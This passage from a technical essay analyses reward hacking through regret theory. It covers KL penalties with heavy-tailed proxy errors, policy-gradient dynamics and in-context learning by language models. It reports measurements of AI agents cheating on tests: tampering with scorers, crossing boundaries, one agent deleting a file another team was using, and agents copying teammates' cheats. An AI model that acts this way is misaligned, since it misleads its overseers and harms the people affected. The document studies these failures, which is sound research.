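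The rule also depends on the angle being estimated correctly. If the true reward is more than the assumed θ away from the proxy, stopping early may do no better than ordinary training. The angle gives every option equal weight, however rarely the reference policy chooses it. In the three-option example, the proxy and the true reward are about 128 degrees apart, but their correlation under the reference policy is 0.60 because the hack is rare and has little effect on the correlation. A developer who estimated the angle from typical behaviour could therefore get it badly wrong.

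### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises the main objection to relying on KL penalties. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

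Suppose that under the reference policy, answers with a proxy error of 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion, and answers with an error of a million have a probability of one in $10^{18}$. A policy can add 1 to the average error by raising the probability of either kind of answer.

| Change to the policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 1,000, once in a thousand answers | 0.013 | 1,000 |
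| Error of a million, once in a million answers | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

The more extreme an error in the proxy reward, the less KL divergence a policy needs to exploit it. A policy can therefore earn an enormous proxy reward from very rare answers and otherwise behave like the reference policy, so training doesn't improve the true reward.

If the true reward is bounded and the KL divergence is tiny, Pinsker's inequality still guarantees that the true reward can't be far below the reference policy's, whatever the proxy's errors. With heavy tails, however, a higher proxy reward at a small divergence no longer ensures better answers. A penalty also doesn't force the divergence to stay small when the proxy reward is unlimited. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the divergence and the proxy reward would both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might rise as well.

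How often errors are heavy-tailed is an empirical question. One reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work, asked why the error should have a heavier tail than the true reward. Kwa and colleagues' tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for text sequences that one of the models scored very highly. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out one that would exploit the model more.

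Bounding the proxy reward removes the problem but creates a new error in some tasks. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same if its designers capped the rewards.

Another option is to penalize a different divergence. In the table, the chi-squared divergence rises a thousandfold while the KL divergence almost vanishes, and the Cauchy-Schwarz bound holds as long as the error has a finite variance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for the wider family of Rényi divergences, which includes ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. For a class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting such a divergence keeps the expected proxy reward finite, while limiting KL does not. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy tails and with adversarial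 text, higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to a stronger reward model than KL did.

Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Yet researchers have repeatedly seen over-optimisation with reward models that appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it varies only for mediocre answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then picks out mediocre answers with lucky errors, and the average true reward never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selection favours the top of the mediocre range, so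 it is 1.)

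## Whether trained AI systems behave like no-regret learners

The lower bound on true regret applies to a learner whose average proxy regret goes to zero. A system that never gets close to the highest proxy score might hack less than the bound implies, or it might do badly on both the proxy and the true reward. Developers don't normally train language models with FTRL, so the theory's relevance depends on how closely their training methods resemble FTRL.

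### Policy gradient and the logit rule

Policy-gradient methods give a policy adjustable parameters and repeatedly move them in the direction that raises expected reward. In the simplest case, each option $i$ has its own parameter $\theta_i$, and its probability $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If $u_i$ is the option's payoff and $\bar u$ is the policy's average payoff, the gradient for $\theta_i$ is

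$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u).$$

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) shows that an ordinary gradient step moves each option's parameter in proportion to its probability times its advantage, $u_i-\bar u$.

Natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade proposed in 2001, measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not the parameters. To do this, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix, the Fisher information matrix. In this simple case, the matrix turns any list of numbers $w$ into the list $\pi_i(w_i-\sum_j\pi_jw_j)$. If $w$ is the list of payoffs, the result is exactly the gradient above. Inverting the matrix therefore recovers the payoffs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. With step size α, the update is

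$$\pi_{i,t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_{i,t}\,e^{\alpha u_{i,t}}.$$

If the policy starts with equal probabilities, then after many rounds each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of α times its total past payoff. This is the logit rule with η = 1/α. The η of 84.9 in the honest-or-hack example corresponds to a step size α of 0.0118, and the regret bound is still 118. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes each update as the policy that maximises α times expected payoff minus the KL divergence from the previous policy. Natural policy gradient is therefore the extreme case of resetting the reference policy, because it resets after every update.

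In tasks with several steps, each action's payoff is its action value, the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action and then follows its current policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural policy gradient uses these values to run a separate exponential-weights learner in every state. Because action values include later consequences, this learner would stop tampering with the reviewer's tools in the earlier coding example, where tampering raises reward by 0.2 now but lowers it by 0.7 in the next round.

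Ordinary policy gradient keeps the factor $\pi_i$, so it learns rare behaviour much more slowly. Suppose the hack again scores 0.1 more than honest work and both methods use a step size of 0.0118.

| Initial share of hacking | Rounds until half of work is hacked, natural gradient | Same, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,900 | 5,600 |
| 1% | 3,900 | 46,000 |
| One in a million | 11,700 | 425 million |

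A larger step size would shorten the times in both columns proportionally. Under the natural gradient, the delay before a hack matters grows only with the logarithm of the odds against it. Under the ordinary gradient, the delay is roughly proportional to how rare the hack is, so a very rare hack may never matter in a training run of realistic length.

### What changes in a large model

A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{5000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. Although the logarithm of that number is only about 11,500, the logit bound would guarantee average regret of at most 0.1 only after 2.3 million rounds on a single prompt.

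Because answers share parameters, training on one changes the probability of others. Shang and colleagues analyze this effect in a simplified model where each answer has a list of features. Training on an answer with a positive advantage also raises the scores of answers with similar features and lowers the scores of answers whose features point the opposite way. So a hack can become more likely on tasks where the model has never tried it. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment.

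Training also uses rewards only for the answers the model produces. The exact update in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the value of every action, but in practice developers have to estimate those values from samples. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being a hack and a developer samples eight answers to a prompt 1,000 times, the chance that the hack ever appears is less than 1 per cent. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't correct for rarity the way Melo and Müller's bandit learner does.

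*Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) notes that researchers have linked exponential weights to several practical methods, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). But PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, in one stage of training. A logit learner has no such limit and always adds the whole payoff to its totals.

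Finally, expected reward is a weighted sum of the answers' probabilities, but it is not concave as a function of the model's parameters. It can have long, nearly flat stretches where training makes little progress. Melo's proof does not cover a learner stuck on one of these stretches, and developers stop training after a limited number of updates whether or not the learner has escaped.

### Stalling on mediocre answers

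Shang and colleagues give an example of how severe such a stall can be. The best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. The model starts out giving the best answer 1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 20 per cent. The average reward is therefore −0.62, which gives the two answers large advantages of 1.62 and 1.42. But ordinary policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, so the mediocre answer's parameter rises about 17 times as fast as the best answer's. Once the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, the advantages of the answers it still produces are close to zero, and progress almost stops.

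A natural-gradient learner would soon stop favoring the mediocre answer. The best answer gains 0.2 more per round, so with a step size of 0.1 it would become as likely as the mediocre one after about 150 rounds.

A wrong reward can help here. If the proxy gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, that answer's advantage becomes negative and the model moves directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If $p$ is the best answer's initial probability, the time needed is at least of order $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct reward and at most of order $1/p$ with the wrong one. For a best answer that starts at one in a million, these bounds guarantee only that the correct reward takes about three times as long, ignoring constants.

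Other errors make little difference. A bad answer whose score is too high, but still below the model's average, generally won't gain probability. Errors on very rare answers also have little effect for a while, but this is guaranteed only if the answers' initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. A proxy can also do harm without causing reward hacking. If it gives a bad answer a middling score, the model can stall on that answer even though the best answer still scores highest.

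These proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a simple model. Shang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. One such instruction was to start the response with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave the model half a point for each instruction it followed, and an all-or-nothing reward gave it one point only if it followed both. When one instruction was noticeably easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In some other cases, partial credit taught both instructions quickly even where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so initial difficulty doesn't determine which reward is better.

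Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks a better answer first. Shang and colleagues adjusted this measure to ignore mistakes in which the worse answer still scores below the language model's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the original did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a proxy's errors from the proxy alone, although this is possible for a logit learner that sees every payoff.

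### Learning within a conversation

Language models can also learn from results earlier in the conversation, without any change to their parameters. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of learning has vanishing regret in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*. In each round, they showed a model the losses of every option in all previous rounds and asked for its probability of choosing each option in the next one, without telling it to minimise regret. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all long since superseded.

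In most of Park and colleagues' tests, including those with random losses, losses that followed a trend, and repeated games, regret appeared to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. They fitted a line to log regret against log T, where a slope of 1 means that regret grows in proportion to T and a slope of 0.5 means that it grows like √T. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). In the longest tests, GPT-4o played 500 rounds and saw only each option's total loss.

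| Losses | GPT-4o | FTRL | Hannan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, normal | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

With a slope of 0.85, doubling the number of rounds reduces average regret by only about 10 per cent. Park and colleagues also checked whether average regret fell in more than half of the rounds. But no finite test can establish that average regret vanishes. For example, a learner whose regret after $t$ rounds is $10+t$ would pass both tests, although its average regret never falls below 1.

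GPT-4 did poorly against a more hostile opponent. After seeing the model's probabilities, the opponent assigned a loss of 10 to the more probable option and 0 to the other. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.8 then loses 8 a round on average, while always choosing the better of the two options would have lost at most 5, so its regret is at least 3 a round. Over 20 repetitions, Park and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to T. The same was true when losses alternated between the options with some noise. A Hannan-consistent learner's regret must grow more slowly than T on every sequence, so these models did not qualify, despite their good results elsewhere.

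The models did well on some sequences that would defeat a learner without randomness. When the better option alternated, GPT-4 identified the pattern and predicted the next round. In another patterned test, it had negative regret when given the full history, but much higher regret than FTRL when given only the totals. A logit learner would behave identically in both cases because it uses only the totals.

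### Why random choice might emerge

Park and colleagues explain the cases with low regret using quantal response, a random utility model of human decisions. They apply it to total past payoffs, as Melo does. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training a model to predict text produces this behaviour.

Suppose each option has a hidden average loss, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The training text reports $t$ noisy observations of each option's loss, with noise of variance 1, and then names the option with the lowest hidden loss. A model that predicts the text well must give each option the probability that its hidden loss is the lowest. Given the observations, each hidden loss is normally distributed with mean (total observed loss)/$(t+1)$ and variance $1/(t+1)$. Multiplying by $t+1$ shows that the model chooses the option with the lowest sum of total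 observed loss and a normal shock of scale $\sqrt{t+1}$. This is Hannan's rule, with randomness that grows at the square-root rate needed for no-regret learning.

The model learned only from options with fixed average losses, yet its rule has vanishing regret even when an opponent chooses the losses. When Park and colleagues fitted the size of the shocks to GPT-4's choices, the fitted model predicted GPT-4's behaviour well where regret was low and badly where GPT-4 failed. They acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

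"Do LLM Agents Have Regret?" also reports training small models on a "regret loss". The training procedure generates many sequences of losses, computes the model's regret on each and gives the most weight to the sequences with the highest regret. It needs no labels for the right choice. The paper proves that for a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified component of a language model, the parameters that minimise a version of this loss implement FTRL with a squared regulariser. In experiments, the trained models had regret comparable to FTRL's on the two sequences where GPT-4 had high regret, though GPT-4 still did better in repeated games.

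All these tests measured regret with the same losses the model received. Training on a regret loss computed from a proxy would reduce only proxy regret.

### From gold rewards to cheating rates

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published an early study of how proxy and true reward separate during optimisation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in 2022. Like Ackermann and colleagues' later experiments, it used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and smaller models as proxies. As the three researchers optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

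$$\text{best-of-}N:\; d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad\text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. The gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. The curves show how both rewards change with distance from a starting model, but they don't compare either reward with that of the best fixed option.

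Current measurements of deployed models mostly count cheating. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the test covers 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

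| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that every model AISI had checked attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at 12.6 per cent. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating rate, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Its figures are lower bounds, because the language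 model that reviewed the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

Agents' behaviour also changes with what they have seen others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 per cent did. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. A learner that adds up payoffs would be expected to copy the accepted cheat, but it would avoid the rejected one if it treated rejection as a low payoff. Imitation therefore seems to explain these results better than regret minimisation.

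### Measuring both kinds of regret

Regret depends on what each option would have earned as well as how often a model cheats. Given the honest-or-hack payoffs, one can convert between a cheating rate and regret.

| Behaviour over 10,000 rounds | Cheating rate | Average proxy regret | Average true regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0.100 | 0 |
| Cheats at a steady 8% | 8% | 0.092 | 0.08 |
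| Logit learner, η = 84.9 | 94% | 0.006 | 0.94 |
| Always cheats | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

A model that rarely cheats has high proxy regret if cheating scores higher than honest work, but an honest model has none if cheating scores no better. Gray Swan's cheating rates alone can't distinguish these cases. They also describe finished models on separate runs, so they can't show whether regret per round shrinks with experience.

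To measure both kinds of regret, researchers would need tasks where they know the proxy score and the true reward of every run. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a possible starting point. Its coding and terminal tasks contain planted hacks that a program can detect without a human or AI judge. Researchers would still have to assign a true reward to each outcome and watch for hacks that nobody planted.

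They would then need to know what the alternatives would have earned. For each task, they could restart the environment from the same state and run a fixed honest policy and a fixed hacking policy as well as the learner. If payoffs from single runs have a standard deviation of 1, measuring a policy's average payoff with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 runs. Where earlier actions affect later payoffs, each fixed policy has to run from the beginning so that the comparison measures policy regret.

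The experiment would have to give the learner itself many rounds with feedback, through training updates or within a conversation, and use several run lengths. The payoffs should also change during some runs, including in response to the learner's probabilities, because GPT-4's failures appeared only on difficult sequences.

To help separate reward-seeking from habit, researchers could add a condition that lowers the hack's proxy score from 0.6 to 0.4, below that of honest work, and leaves everything else the same. A no-regret learner would then give up the hack. A model that had picked up hacking as a habit, like Vaid's agents that copied rejected cheats, might keep hacking and do badly on both rewards.
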